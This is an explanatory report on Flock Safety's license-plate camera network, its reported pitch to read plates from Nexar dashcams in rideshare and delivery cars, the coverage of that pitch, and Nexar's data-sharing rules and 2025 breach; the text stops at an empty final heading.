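# Flock Safety's plan to read license plates from dashcams in Uber and Lyft cars

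## What are license-plate readers, and what does Flock Safety do with them?

A license-plate reader is a camera with software that reads the plates of passing vehicles and stores each plate number with the time and place. Police and vendors also call it an automated license-plate reader, ALPR or LPR. American police have adopted these cameras over the past couple of decades. The best-known US network belongs to Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras are mostly on roadside poles.

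In August 2025, Flock wrote a presentation for the Georgia attorney general's office that listed a partnership with Nexar, which makes dashcams (in-car cameras that film the road and sometimes the cabin). The partnership was to cover 350,000 devices in Uber, Lyft and delivery vehicles. The news site 404 Media reported on the presentation a year later, and Flock said the partnership had never gone into effect. The value of such a deal to Flock and the objections to it both depend on what the company's fixed cameras already do.

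### One car, one camera

A Flock camera uses solar power and a cellular connection, and takes still pictures of passing cars. Each picture stays on the device only until it has uploaded to Flock's storage in Amazon's cloud, according to Flock Safety's answers on the website of Westfield, Indiana. Software in the cloud turns the plate into text and identifies the issuing state and the car's make, color and type. It also identifies features such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker, according to *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System* (Stanley, 2022), a critical paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

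A license-plate reader produces "reads," each a record of one plate at one time and place. A read does not include the driver's name, and Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026) says the plate readers do not use facial recognition. But police can look up a plate's registered owner from other sources.

Flock's system then compares the read with hotlists, which are lists of wanted plates. One comes from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the bureau's main criminal database, and others come from Amber Alerts for missing children. Customers can also create their own. Flock Safety slides in a city council's meeting papers show sample alerts, including one for a suspended student entering a campus. If the Corolla's plate and state match an entry, nearby officers get an alert, usually within seconds. Flock stores the read even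 if nothing matches.

Mistakes at this stage can lead police to stop the wrong driver at gunpoint. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley (2026), wrote that the software scores its confidence in every read and sends no alert on a doubtful one, and that an officer should check the plate by eye before acting. Langley reports fewer than nine errors per million alerts, but that figure includes only the errors that somebody reported. Some years ago, IPVM, a research group that covers the video surveillance industry, tested Flock's software and found that it got the issuing state wrong about 10% of the time, as Stanley noted. Flock says it now retrains its models weekly, so the rate may well have fallen.

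### Alerts and past movements

Alerts and searches of past movements use the same cameras but need very different amounts of data. For an alert, police already know which plate they want, so the system could immediately delete every other read. Stanley concedes that plate readers would pose few risks to civil liberties if they only checked plates against legitimate, well-kept hotlists. A search of past movements works only if the system has kept the reads of every car, since nobody knows beforehand which one will matter.

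Police used Flock cameras to identify a car without knowing its plate number after the shooting at Brown University on December 13, 2025, which killed two people and wounded eight. Investigators in Providence had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates, but no plate number to put on a hotlist. According to Gioino (2026), in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*, they searched 30 days of reads from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since December 1. They got the plate number from the pictures, used it to find the rental company, and within a week had traced the suspect to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

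The cameras gather the same kind of history on people who aren't suspected of anything. A lawsuit by the Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm, revealed that cameras had recorded one Virginia resident 526 times in four months and another 849 times, or roughly four and seven times a day, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). Officers can also search without a plate number. The Texas Tribune (2026) gives "Blue Toyota Corolla, bumper stickers" as an example of a search that Flock's software can answer.

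A search can reach only as far back as the customer keeps its reads. Flock's default had been 30 days since the company's founding, and still was when Flock wrote the presentation. On August 13, 2026, Langley announced a new default of seven days, along with an "Evidence Mode" that lets detectives preserve particular reads for an active case. The reasoning was that police run over 90% of searches without a full plate within a week. In the Providence case, though, a seven-day limit would already have erased the passes from the first days of December.

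The new default applies only to new police customers. Existing police customers keep their current retention periods, as do businesses and other private customers. Some contracts set much longer periods. Gioino reported that the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department found an agreement under which Flock keeps all the data for five years.

### Who pays, and who can search

Langley founded Flock in 2017 with two former colleagues, Paige Todd and Matt Feury, after a string of break-ins in metro Atlanta. The first customers were homeowners' associations, which still made up more than 40% of the business four years later. Police contracts have since become a larger share, and businesses, schools and hospitals buy cameras too. Langley said in 2020, in remarks that Stanley quotes, that a neighborhood or a mall might pay for a camera while the police were often the only ones looking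 at it. Flock now says that each private customer decides whether to share its reads with police.

By default, only the customer who paid for a camera can see what it reads. A police department can share its cameras' reads with another agency one-to-one, or it can join a wider pool. In a network search, police query reads from other agencies' cameras as well as their own. The largest pool for these searches is Flock's National Lookup Tool. In August 2025, Flock told the office of Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, that 75% of its police customers had enrolled in the tool. A likely reason, which Wyden (2025) pointed to in a letter to the company that October, is that a department may search the pool only if it shares its own cameras' reads. A small town with a dozen cameras can therefore search reads from much of the country by sharing its own.

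The Texas Tribune found in state records that some searches by Texas police have covered more than 7,000 camera networks at once. Officers need no warrant for these searches. Wyden's letter cites records of 11.4 million nationwide searches over six months, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a records request. In more than 14% of those searches, the only reason the officer gave was "investigation", with no case number.

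Since December 2025, Flock has required every search to include a standard offense type, and it plans to require a case code by the end of 2026, except in emergencies. Cities can also limit the offenses for which outside agencies may search their cameras. For example, a city could allow searches for stolen cars but block searches for immigration enforcement.

### Federal agencies

Flock had assured state and local customers that it gave no access to the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the federal border and immigration agencies. That was untrue for part of 2025. In August 2025, the Denver station 9 News revealed that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could search the network directly. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More Than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* then showed the extent of that access and quoted a police department that had not known it was sharing data with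 CBP.

On August 25, Langley (2025) acknowledged in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that some of Flock's public statements had been inaccurate. The company had run pilot programs with CBP and with Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In September, according to Wyden, Flock officials confirmed to the senator's staff that the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service had also had access. CBP had made about 200 searches and HSI about 175. Flock blamed "internal miscommunication" for what it had told customers. Wyden concluded that abuse of the cameras was inevitable and advised communities to reconsider having them.

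Flock says both federal pilots have ended. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) dates the HSI pilot from March 3 to May 1, 2025, and the CBP pilot from May 9 to August 24. Flock wrote the presentation that same August. The company says federal agencies have had no part in statewide or national lookups since the pilots ended. They can search a local agency's cameras only if that agency agrees to share with them, and the setting is off by default.

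The same page answers the question in its title with an unqualified no. That may be true now, but in the spring of 2025 Flock worked with HSI, which is part of ICE. The page also omits the Secret Service from what it presents as a complete list of past federal pilots.

A few hundred searches are not many compared with 11.4 million. Federal agents' indirect access through local police probably matters more. Wyden describes local officers who ran immigration searches at the request of federal agents, and others who gave agents their passwords. Flock's records list these searches as local, and the new limits on federal accounts don't apply to them. Flock offers filters that block searches whose stated reason mentions immigration or abortion, and it switches them on in several states. Wyden pointed out that an officer can get past them by typing "investigation". The newer offense types and case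 codes make that harder, but they still rely on what the officer enters.

### The size of the company

Published camera counts range from 80,000 to more than 130,000, largely because they cover different sets of cameras. The figure of 80,000, from August 2025, is the number of Flock cameras that CBP could search, so it excludes any that their owners had not shared. A year later, Flock gave a figure of over 120,000 in Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras and maps them from volunteers' reports, had 133,607 on its map on August 20, 2026. That total includes every manufacturer, and SlashGear puts Flock's share at 82%, or about 110,000. Volunteers will have missed some cameras, so this estimate is fairly consistent with Flock's own count.

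Flock says more than 5,000 police agencies use its technology. Its investors valued it at $8.3 billion in April 2026, or $8.4 billion in some reports, and its annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of the year. Over half of its new revenue now comes from drones, video cameras, gunshot detectors and other products besides plate readers.

After months of news about officers misusing the system and cities cancelling contracts, Flock shed 18% of its staff in October through voluntary departures, according to Primack (2026) in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*. On December 2 it cut another 391 of its 1,409 jobs. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) attributed the December layoffs to slower growth than the company had expected, and noted that Flock did not name the misuse cases as a cause.

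### The case for the cameras

Flock argues that plate readers find stolen cars, missing people and wanted suspects whom police would otherwise miss. Langley wrote that the system detected over 20,000 stolen cars and over 1,000 missing people in July 2026. A detected car is not necessarily recovered, however, and the figures don't include an estimate of how many of these cars and people police would have found without the system.

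Flock's fullest evidence is its survey of nearly 700 customer agencies, published as *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026). The company estimates from the responses that its products played a part in 20% of the cases its police customers solved in 2025, and helped find about 10,000 missing people. The 20% figure is based on 307 agencies' own estimates of how much Flock had helped them, which the company weighted with FBI crime data and projected onto its other customers. Repeated resampling gave a range of 8,000 to 19,600 for missing people. The responses are customers' impressions of a product they chose to buy, and Flock itself describes its overall total of about a million investigations as a directional estimate.

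An older Flock study credited the company with helping to solve 10% of reported US crime. Johnny Nhan, a Texas Christian University researcher who provided academic oversight for the study, later told 404 Media that police departments' records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics (*Researcher Who Oversaw Flock Surveillance Study Now Has Concerns About It*).

Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists and former police officers, have better evidence. They used the month when each of 216 agencies switched on its first fixed cameras, and compared car theft in those agencies' areas with car theft in the areas of about 1,800 other agencies. Flock supplied the installation dates but did not fund the work, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). In the year after the cameras went up, car thefts fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group. Other property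 crime did not fall as much, so a general drop in crime is a less likely explanation.

The researchers are more cautious about the other results in their City Journal summary. The share of thefts that ended in an arrest rose by about 16%, but the rise began before departments started using the cameras, probably because they buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. Stolen cars were no more likely to be recovered overall, but those that were recovered came back about six hours sooner.

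That last result seems to conflict with Flock's survey, in which 42% of agencies reported that Flock had a part in recovering at least half of their stolen cars. Both can be true if the cameras often help to find cars that would have turned up anyway. The 11% drop in theft is the best-supported figure in Flock's favor. The evidence that Flock helps find missing people and wanted suspects still consists of the company's estimates and individual successes like the one in Providence.

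## What did Flock propose, and was the deal ever made?

Flock probably never had a working deal with Nexar, although it wrote about one as if it existed. In the August 2025 presentation for the Georgia attorney general's office, it listed a Nexar partnership next to cameras that were already in its network. That same month, it told a reporter it was only exploring a relationship with Nexar. A year later, it said it had never executed the partnership. Neither company has explained what happened in between.

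### How the presentation became public

Jason Hunyar, who lives in the Atlanta suburb of Dunwoody and blogs about Flock, obtained the presentation through a public records request, according to the technology site TechSpot. 404 Media published the story in August 2026 as *Flock Pitched a Plan To Turn Uber and Lyft Drivers Into Roaming Surveillance Vehicles*.

Hunyar had been filing requests about Flock since late 2025. He told the Atlanta television station WSB-TV that he started out thinking about his infant son, who had "been tracked since before he was born". Other records he obtained showed that more than 17 million searches had included data from Dunwoody's cameras. The Houston police ran 961,395 of them. Most of these were probably network searches that covered Dunwoody and thousands of other places, rather than searches about Dunwoody itself.

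Another request produced logs of who had opened the city's cameras. Hunyar's *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?* used them to show that Flock sales staff had looked through cameras at a Jewish community center, including one in a children's gymnastics room. According to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*, Flock confirmed the access but said it was for sales demonstrations in a program the city had joined, and objected to how Hunyar described it. Hunyar interprets the records as an opponent of Flock who wants Dunwoody to cancel its contract. His opposition matters less for the presentation, because Flock wrote it and none of the coverage reports that Flock disputed its authenticity.

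A government office released the presentation, a public record, to a resident who asked for it, as The Next Web explains at the end of *Flock pitched turning 350,000 Uber and Lyft drivers into a roaming surveillance network*. Some outlets called the presentation "leaked", which usually means that an insider passed on something confidential. They include The Next Web, in the same article, and the car site Jalopnik, in *According To Leaked Pitch, Flock Cameras Were Once Nearly Put In Ubers And Lyfts* (Wieland, 2026).

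Tom's Guide's *Flock reportedly planned to co-opt Uber and Lyft vehicles* makes a more serious mistake by calling the presentation "internal". The presentation was for a state office, so it is evidence of what Flock wanted that office to believe, and companies have an obvious reason to make their networks sound large. An internal document would be fairly good evidence of what Flock's own staff believed about the deal.

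### The wording

Flock wrote that "Hundreds of Commercial Business and HOA in GA are part of the network", meaning businesses and homeowners' associations in Georgia. It then added, "Plus Nexar partnership which includes 350k Uber/Lyft and other delivery service devices." The data blog FlowingData reproduces this two-sentence passage from 404 Media's article.

The businesses and homeowners' associations were already part of Flock's network. Flock presented the dashcams as part of it too, by adding Nexar with "plus" and writing "includes" instead of "would include". It didn't use the words "planned", "proposed" or "exploring". An official who saw only this passage would reasonably have concluded that Flock had a deal with Nexar, and might well have thought that the dashcams were already sending data to the network.

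A salesperson would have an obvious reason to include the line. CBP could search about 80,000 fixed Flock cameras that month, and Nexar's 350,000 devices would have been more than four times as many.

Apart from the number, though, Flock gave almost no details:

- It gave no start date, and no indication of whether any dashcam had sent it anything yet.
- It didn't specify what it would receive, which could have been plate numbers, full images, or images with the plates blurred.
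- It left out who would be able to search the data, and whether the drivers had agreed.
- It didn't say where the cars were. The mention of Georgia belongs to the sentence about businesses and homeowners' associations.

Flock named Uber and Lyft, but probably only to show what kind of work the drivers did. Nothing in the wording suggests that either company had agreed to take part or even knew about the idea.

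The two sentences don't mention license plates either. 404 Media, which had the presentation, reported that Flock planned to use the dashcams to scan the plates of cars that the drivers passed. The quoted words would also fit a looser arrangement, such as giving detectives access to Nexar's pictures of a street, though scanning plates is the obvious purpose given Flock's business, and other slides may have spelled it out. Joseph Cox, who has covered the plan for 404 Media from the start, described it in similarly general terms in 2025. He said in the site's *Behind the Blog* that, as he understood it, Flock wanted to use images from Nexar's dashcams, and that there were still "many, many questions" about what the integration would look like.

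### What the companies told reporters

Cox (2025) first reported on the plan in *Flock Wants to Partner With Consumer Dashcam Company* on August 27, 2025, almost a year before the presentation became public. A tipster and a second source, who confirmed the tip, both described an integration in its early stages. They spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. Flock replied by email that it was exploring a relationship with Nexar but didn't currently have a product with the company. Cox added that it was unclear, both technically and legally, how Flock could use Nexar's data.

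The exact date of the presentation isn't public, so Flock may have written it before or after that email. Either way, Flock described the same deal quite differently within a month. It planned to tell the attorney general's office about a partnership covering 350,000 devices, but told a reporter that it was exploring a relationship.

A week later, on September 4, Cox (2025) reported in *This Company Turns Dashcams into 'Virtual CCTV Cameras.' Then Hackers Got In* that a hacker had broken into Nexar's systems and found an internal list of organizations with access to its data, which included Flock. Cox had asked both companies about it, and a Flock spokesperson answered that they "do not currently have an integration" and that Flock had no products available for customers.

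Bruno Fernandez-Ruiz, Nexar's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Cox that Flock had access to CityStream, a Nexar product built on images of roads, "as part of our collective partnership evaluation". He said that Flock could get only blurred data this way.

So some of Nexar's data was available to Flock by September 2025. But Nexar blurs the license plates in CityStream images, so if Fernandez-Ruiz was right, Flock couldn't have read plates from them. It could still have used them to judge, for example, how much of a city the dashcams covered or how often a car passed the same corner.

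Flock's presence on the list isn't good evidence of a finished deal either. Microsoft and Amazon were also on it, and both told Cox they had only evaluated Nexar's data or imagery.

Flock worded its 2025 replies narrowly. Its statements that it had no current integration and no product could have been true even if it expected to sign a contract soon. In August 2026 it went further and said in an email that it had never executed the partnership, according to 404 Media as quoted by FlowingData.

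"Executed" is slightly ambiguous here. Flock may have meant that nobody ever signed an agreement, which is the usual sense for a contract, or that the companies signed one but didn't carry it out. Either way, the partnership would not have supplied police with reads from Nexar's dashcams, though this doesn't rule out the evaluation that Fernandez-Ruiz described.

### Which account should we believe?

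It is possible that the presentation was accurate and Flock misled 404 Media. On August 25, 2025, two days before the first Nexar story, Langley admitted that some of Flock's public statements about federal agencies were inaccurate and promised that the company would correct the public record where it had given incomplete information. Langley was addressing federal access, not Nexar, but the admission is a reason not to accept Flock's denial on the company's word alone.

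Other people's accounts support the denial. Both of Cox's anonymous sources said the integration was at an early stage, and they had no apparent reason to play it down, since they were the ones revealing it. Fernandez-Ruiz independently called it an evaluation at a time when a false answer would have been risky, because a hacker had copies of internal Nexar files.

There is also no reported case of a police search returning a plate read from a Nexar dashcam. That's weaker evidence, because police don't usually publish their search results. But residents like Hunyar have spent months going through Flock's logs and sharing settings, and a feed from hundreds of thousands of private cars would have been difficult to hide for a year.

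It's much more likely that Flock described an unfinished deal as if it were finished, perhaps innocently. Businesses use "partnership" loosely, sometimes for little more than a series of meetings. "Includes" may have referred to the drivers among Nexar's customers rather than to devices Flock could already use. Another slide or the presenter may also have made clear that the companies were still talking.

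Even on the most charitable of these readings, the line was misleading as written. A law-enforcement office deciding how useful Flock would be needs to know whether the network has 350,000 extra cameras or Flock only hopes to add them. Flock hasn't said whether it told the attorney general's office that the deal never went ahead.

The Next Web, however, argues from the presentation that Flock's denial doesn't settle the matter, because the idea was "far enough along to pitch to law enforcement as a product". This is partly right, since Flock was evidently confident enough to put the partnership in writing for a state government, which goes beyond brainstorming. But a company can pitch a product long before building it, and everyone who described the state of the work in August and September 2025 said it was at an early stage.

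The presentation added the figure of 350,000 and the focus on rideshare and delivery work to what Cox had reported a year earlier. The 2025 story was about dashcams in personal cars generally, and rideshare drivers were only one of several groups that Nexar marketed to. The presentation also showed that Flock was already using the deal to promote its network to a government office.

### Why the deal fell through

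Nobody has said why or when the talks ended. The last public sign of them is Fernandez-Ruiz's comment of September 4, 2025, so they could have ended at any point in the following eleven months.

Flock's planned deal with Ring, Amazon's home-security company, ended much more openly. In October 2025 the two companies announced that they intended to connect Flock with Ring's Community Requests feature, which police use to ask residents for video. In February 2026 Ring announced that they had jointly cancelled the plan. In a statement reproduced in FlowingData's *Ring cancels partnership with law enforcement supplier Flock* (2026), Ring said the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", though that may not have been the only reason. Ring also told its customers that none of their videos had gone to Flock. Nexar's customers got no explanation or clear end date,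 perhaps because there was no announced launch to call off.

Several explanations for the end of the Nexar talks are plausible:

- **The hack.** It exposed recordings from inside customers' cars just as the first story about Flock was circulating, and Nexar may have wanted to avoid a second privacy controversy.
- **The law.** Cox pointed out that some states restrict the use of plate readers, which would be awkward for cameras that cross state lines whenever their drivers do.
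- **The product.** Flock may have decided during the evaluation that the images weren't good enough for its purposes, or that they cost too much.
- **Bad publicity.** Flock had already dropped one plan under pressure that year. It had intended to use hacked data in Nova, a tool for getting from a license plate to a person, and gave this up after 404 Media's reporting and objections from inside the company.

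There's no direct evidence for any of these, but Techdirt's *Flock Once Tried To Turn Every Ride Share Driver Into Part Of...* (2026) refers to a "negative press-provoked pause" as though the cause were established. Bad publicity is a reasonable guess given the timing, but the talks continued for at least a week after the first story, since Fernandez-Ruiz was still describing an evaluation on September 4.

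Techdirt's argument that Flock could try again is stronger. Flock says it never executed a partnership, but it hasn't promised to stay away from dashcams in future. Tom's Guide suggests a possible motive. Opponents have mapped Flock's cameras and cut down some of the poles, and cameras in moving cars would be far harder to map or damage. This is speculation, and the article offers no sign that Flock has revived the idea.

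### Errors in the coverage

Much of the coverage simply retold 404 Media's article, and several outlets added things that neither the quoted passage nor Flock's statements support.

Flock's plan involved Nexar dashcams that were already in drivers' cars, as Tom's Guide correctly explains. TechSpot wrongly describes plans to fit Flock's own cameras to 350,000 rideshare and delivery vehicles, all of them in Georgia, and The Next Web makes a related mistake when it writes of a plan to equip drivers with dashcams. The use of existing cameras is a large part of why the idea attracted Flock and why it worries critics. Getting data from them may require only a contract with their maker, while fitting 350,000 cars with new cameras would take years and require the drivers' cooperation.

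The figure of 350,000 devices almost certainly covered a much larger area than Georgia, probably the whole country. Reading it as a Georgia figure is also a mistake, though an easy one, since Flock mentioned the state in the sentence just before the one about Nexar. Georgia has about 11 million people, so 350,000 devices there would mean one rideshare or delivery dashcam for roughly every 32 residents. According to Cox, Nexar's website at the time said its data came from a total of 700,000 vehicles, and it's not believable that half of them were doing rideshare and delivery work in one state.

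The evidence doesn't establish that Flock cameras "nearly" went into Ubers and Lyfts, as Wieland's headline puts it, and the cameras would have been Nexar's. An evaluation with blurred images could have come weeks or years before a launch. If the two anonymous sources were right that the project was at an early stage, a launch was probably not close, at least in August 2025.

The Next Web has no basis for its claim that passengers "certainly would not have been told" about the data collection. In its introduction, it wrote only that passengers and drivers "may not have known". 404 Media's original sentence, which FlowingData quotes, was that it was unclear whether Uber, Lyft or their drivers would have been aware of the collection, with no mention of passengers. It's quite possible that nobody would have told passengers, but a deal this unfinished may not have had any rules about notice yet.

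404 Media went beyond its evidence here too. In the sentence just before, it described a plan to "conscript" the drivers, which implies that they would have had no choice. That is hard to reconcile with not knowing whether they would have been aware.

Techdirt contradicts itself about Flock's response. It reports that Flock "went on the record" to deny that the partnership had materialized, but a few paragraphs later claims that none of the companies, including Flock, had responded with an official statement or even a "no comment". The second claim is wrong about Flock, though Uber, Lyft and Nexar did not respond when 404 Media contacted them in 2026. Techdirt uses the supposed silence to argue that the project may still be active. It also refers to police departments that "loved the proposal", but the only audience anyone has identified is the attorney general's office.

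Carscoops' *Flock Reportedly Pitched Turning 350,000 Ubers And Lyfts Into License Plate Scanners* (2026) is more careful and labels most of its claims as reported. But it attributes to the presentation the idea of a roaming private network that many organizations might be able to search. That is a sensible guess about where a deal could have led, since Flock's customers share plate reads with one another, but the quoted passage doesn't mention who would have had access.

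Carscoops also calls the partnership "proposed", and 404 Media's headline calls it a "plan". Both words fit what Flock told reporters, but they are more favorable to the company than its own presentation, which described the partnership as already in place.

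## What is Nexar's dashcam network, and whose cars are in it?

Nexar sells dashcams to drivers, then sells images and data from those dashcams to companies and governments. It says its whole network has 350,000 cameras. Flock gave the same number in the presentation for rideshare and delivery vehicles alone. Flock probably described every camera in Nexar's network as belonging to an Uber, Lyft or delivery driver, when most of the cars more likely belong to ordinary motorists.

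### What Nexar sells

Nexar makes connected dashcams, which upload video, images or location to its servers. Eran Shir and Bruno Fernandez-Ruiz co-founded the company, which has headquarters in Tel Aviv and New York. Drivers mostly buy the dashcams to have evidence after a crash. When the camera detects a collision, it saves the clip and backs it up online. According to Nexar's homepage, a $9.99-a-month cellular plan adds live streaming, alerts when someone touches the parked car, and unlimited storage.

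Some Nexar dashcams film the cabin as well as the road, which appeals to rideshare drivers who worry about violent passengers, as the Phoenix radio station KJZZ noted. Nexar offers rideshare drivers a discount. Under Nexar's *Privacy policy* (2025), an Uber driver can have Uber send insurance details directly to Nexar. So Nexar does have rideshare customers, but its connection to Uber is for insurance claims and doesn't involve license plates.

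Nexar's main data product is CityStream, a map of roads built from dashcam images. Software identifies features such as speed-limit signs, work zones and potholes, records their locations, and compares new images with older ones to find changes. Nexar publishes a version that anyone can view and charges for fuller access. A city might use it to find damaged roads, and a mapping company might use it to keep its maps current.

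A second product, Virtual Cam, shows one spot over time and is the closest of Nexar's products to police work. In a demonstration video that Cox described, a user picks a location in New York City, sees the latest dashcam image of it, and scrolls back through earlier ones. Nexar markets this as "virtual CCTV cameras" for monitoring particular places. Unlike a CCTV camera, Virtual Cam gets a new picture only when a Nexar car drives past, though that may be often on a busy Manhattan street.

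Nexar also sells driving footage to developers of self-driving cars, who need examples of unusual situations on the road. It advertises 59 million videos a month in *An AI Platform for the Real-World*, its pitch to data customers.

### From the windshield to the customer

The camera itself does the blurring, at least for the images that Nexar sells. According to Nexar's *Driving the Future*, a neural network on the device looks for faces, pedestrians, license plates and the car's own dashboard. The camera then applies a Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbors until the detail is gone, and uploads the result. Nexar's servers add the image to CityStream or Virtual Cam, where customers can see it.

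Nexar also tries to hide who took the picture. It says it leaves out location data near a driver's home and workplace. It has also trained a separate model to detect pictures of a car's interior, because some users point the camera inward.

Nexar's servers also receive unblurred footage. When a driver backs up a clip, the camera uploads the original, with faces and plates visible, because a blurred plate would be little use in an insurance claim. Nexar trains its own software on unblurred footage from both road and cabin cameras. It restricts that footage to its AI development teams and deletes it when the user deletes the original.

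The blurring matters for the Flock plan because it is a software setting that Nexar could change. The camera already has to find each plate to blur it. Nexar could in principle have read the plate first, or given Flock the unblurred video, without modifying the cars.

The blurring isn't perfect either. Nexar's *Privacy Notice for Third Party Provided Services* (2025), which covers vehicle fleets that get their cameras through an insurer or reseller, says the data Nexar derives from footage and shares with mapmaking companies "may include residual Personal Data", including other people's faces and license plates. *Driving the Future* guarantees that shared data is "fully anonymized", but the notice is more believable because no detector finds every plate in billions of images. Still, a few missed plates wouldn't give Flock a useful supply of plate reads.

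### Are there 350,000 rideshare and delivery cars?

Nexar says in *The Nexar Network Explained* (2026) that its entire network has 350,000 connected cameras. Its homepage gives the same number for both its cameras and the drivers who trust them. Nexar doesn't say in either place that these are mainly people who drive for a living.

The mileage suggests that most of Nexar's cameras aren't in the cars of regular Uber or Lyft drivers. Nexar says its 350,000 cameras record more than 100 million miles a month, or about 286 miles each. Someone who drove for Uber 20 hours a week, at an average of 20 miles an hour, would cover about 1,700 miles a month. Fewer than 60,000 such drivers would account for all 100 million miles.

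Nexar's older figures for its size vary widely, but most lead to a similar average. Automotive World reported about 500,000 vehicles in an undated article from when Shir was still chief executive. An old Nexar press release gave over 700,000 vehicles and 3 billion miles a year. The exception is Nexar's *Bringing Taxis Into the Connected Vehicle Era*, which reported just over 50,000 "commuter and professional drivers".

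| Source | Vehicles or cameras | Miles a month | Miles each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar, article on taxis | 50,000 | 60 million | 1,200 |
| Automotive World | 500,000 | 200 million | 400 |
| Nexar, press release | 700,000 | 250 million | 357 |
| Nexar, 2026 | 350,000 | 100 million | 286 |

The 1,200 miles in the first row is much closer to what a network with many working drivers would produce. In the larger networks, the typical camera seems to belong to someone who drives fairly little or has stopped using the camera.

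Flock's figure of 350,000 rideshare or delivery cars has a reasonable explanation, but Nexar's mileage makes it unlikely. In August 2025, when Flock wrote the presentation, Nexar still claimed 700,000 vehicles on its website, exactly twice Flock's figure. Nexar may have told Flock that half its customers did rideshare or delivery work, in which case the match with the 2026 total is a coincidence. But Nexar was then advertising more than 200 million miles a month. Even if the rideshare and delivery cars had driven all of those miles, each would have averaged only about 570 a month. Some people deliver food for just a few hours a week, so an average that low is possible, but it isn't likely across 350,000 cars.

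It's also unclear whether Nexar's mileage includes cameras that contribute no road data because the owner has opted out or the camera lacks a cellular plan. If it doesn't, the average for an active camera would be higher than 286 miles.

The mislabelling is an inference, but a fairly strong one. A Flock salesperson may have misread a figure from Nexar, or Nexar may have described its customers that way during the talks. Nexar hasn't published how many rideshare and delivery drivers are in its network.

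Whether a dashcam belongs to an Uber driver or a commuter makes little difference to a driver whose plate it might have recorded, because both film plates equally well. It matters more to the people who would have been collecting the data. If Flock had got access to Nexar's full network, many of them would have been parents on the school run. They would have had to rely on Nexar to tell them about the arrangement, since they had no employer or ride-hailing app to do so.

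### Nexar's rules on sharing

Nexar contradicts itself on whether drivers have to agree before it shares their images. *The Nexar Network Explained* calls the system opt-in and says the app presents the choice during setup. The homepage describes the same sharing as "On by default", with an opt-out in the settings. In 2025 Fernandez-Ruiz told Cox that sharing was opt-in or opt-out depending on the jurisdiction.

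Under Nexar's privacy policy, which took effect in September 2025, the company shares blurred images with mapmaking companies unless the driver opts out, except where the law requires it to ask first. This supports Fernandez-Ruiz, and the claim that sharing is opt-in is probably wrong for many American drivers. Three Nexar users told Cox they hadn't known the company was putting their dashcam images on a public map.

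Drivers of fleet vehicles have less control. When a company puts Nexar cameras in its vans, the fleet manager decides how Nexar processes the footage and can see the drivers' locations and videos. This presumably applies to some of the delivery vehicles in Nexar's network.

Drivers can delete their recordings, and Nexar then deletes any training data it made from them. But Nexar keeps a perpetual right to use images it has already blurred and separated from the driver's account, on the grounds that it can no longer tell whose they are. A passer-by can ask Nexar to take down an image they appear in, but they must know the image exists and show that they are identifiable in it.

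Nexar promises its customers more protection from police access than its policy guarantees. *The Nexar Network Explained* says police can't get a user's data without a subpoena, and Nexar's help page on privacy says the company does not voluntarily share information with law enforcement. But the policy allows disclosure not only in response to subpoenas, warrants and court orders, but also when Nexar believes in good faith that it is "appropriate" for investigating suspected illegal activity. A separate clause, which doesn't mention courts, lets Nexar share personal data with others to protect the rights, property or safety of any member of the public. Nexar may never have used that clause to give data to police, but it could do so without changing the policy.

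All these limits apply to personal data. Nexar reserves the right to share data with anyone, at its discretion, if it considers the data non-identifiable, so it can sell blurred images to a police department without a subpoena.

The help page goes further than the policy and rules out something very like the Flock plan. Nexar promises there never to let its network become a "digital panopticon" for police or anyone else to monitor individuals, although it adds a qualification about violating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Nexar also promises, without that qualification, that it built the network so that government-sanctioned tools cannot use it to track and locate individuals. Police use plate readers to do that, so Nexar would have had to break or withdraw this promise to supply Flock with plate reads.

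### The 2025 breach

Nexar's rules protect drivers only if the company keeps their footage secure, and in the summer of 2025 it failed to do so. Every Nexar dashcam contained a digital key for uploading files to the company's storage on Amazon Web Services. The key should have only let a camera add its own files, but anyone who extracted it could also read other customers' recordings. The hacker who told Cox about the flaw found more than 130 terabytes of data and said it had taken about two hours to get in.

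Nexar's *Report on a Recent Data Incident* (2025) describes the mistake in more technical terms. The cameras used the key to upload system logs, but the key also gave permission to list all of the company's storage areas and read files outside the log folder. Cox told KJZZ that the key could also delete other people's footage, which the report doesn't mention.

Nexar says its monitoring picked up unusual activity on August 28, the day after Cox first reported that Flock wanted to work with Nexar. It closed the hole on September 2, nearly six days later. Cox said that Nexar fixed the problem only after he contacted the company, and that another security researcher had warned it about a week before that. The two accounts don't directly conflict, but together they suggest that Nexar was slow to act. Nexar's homepage now dates the incident to "early 2025", which is wrong by several months.

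The company also calls the exposed videos "non-identifiable" in its report, because the storage area held no names or phone numbers. That's hard to accept, because many faces were clearly visible in the clips that the hacker gave Cox. The clips included a parent soothing a baby, a person on a video call, and what looked like a rideshare driver picking up passengers. Fernandez-Ruiz said the recordings were users' private backups, which explains why Nexar hadn't blurred them.

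In one case, the hacker noticed a blurred image on the public map from a car heading toward the CIA's headquarters, then found an unblurred video from the same user in the exposed private backups. The video showed the driver leaving the highway near the headquarters and taking the camera off the dashboard. Blurring had hidden the faces and plates in the public image, but the location was enough to draw the hacker's attention to the driver.

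### Who had access to the data

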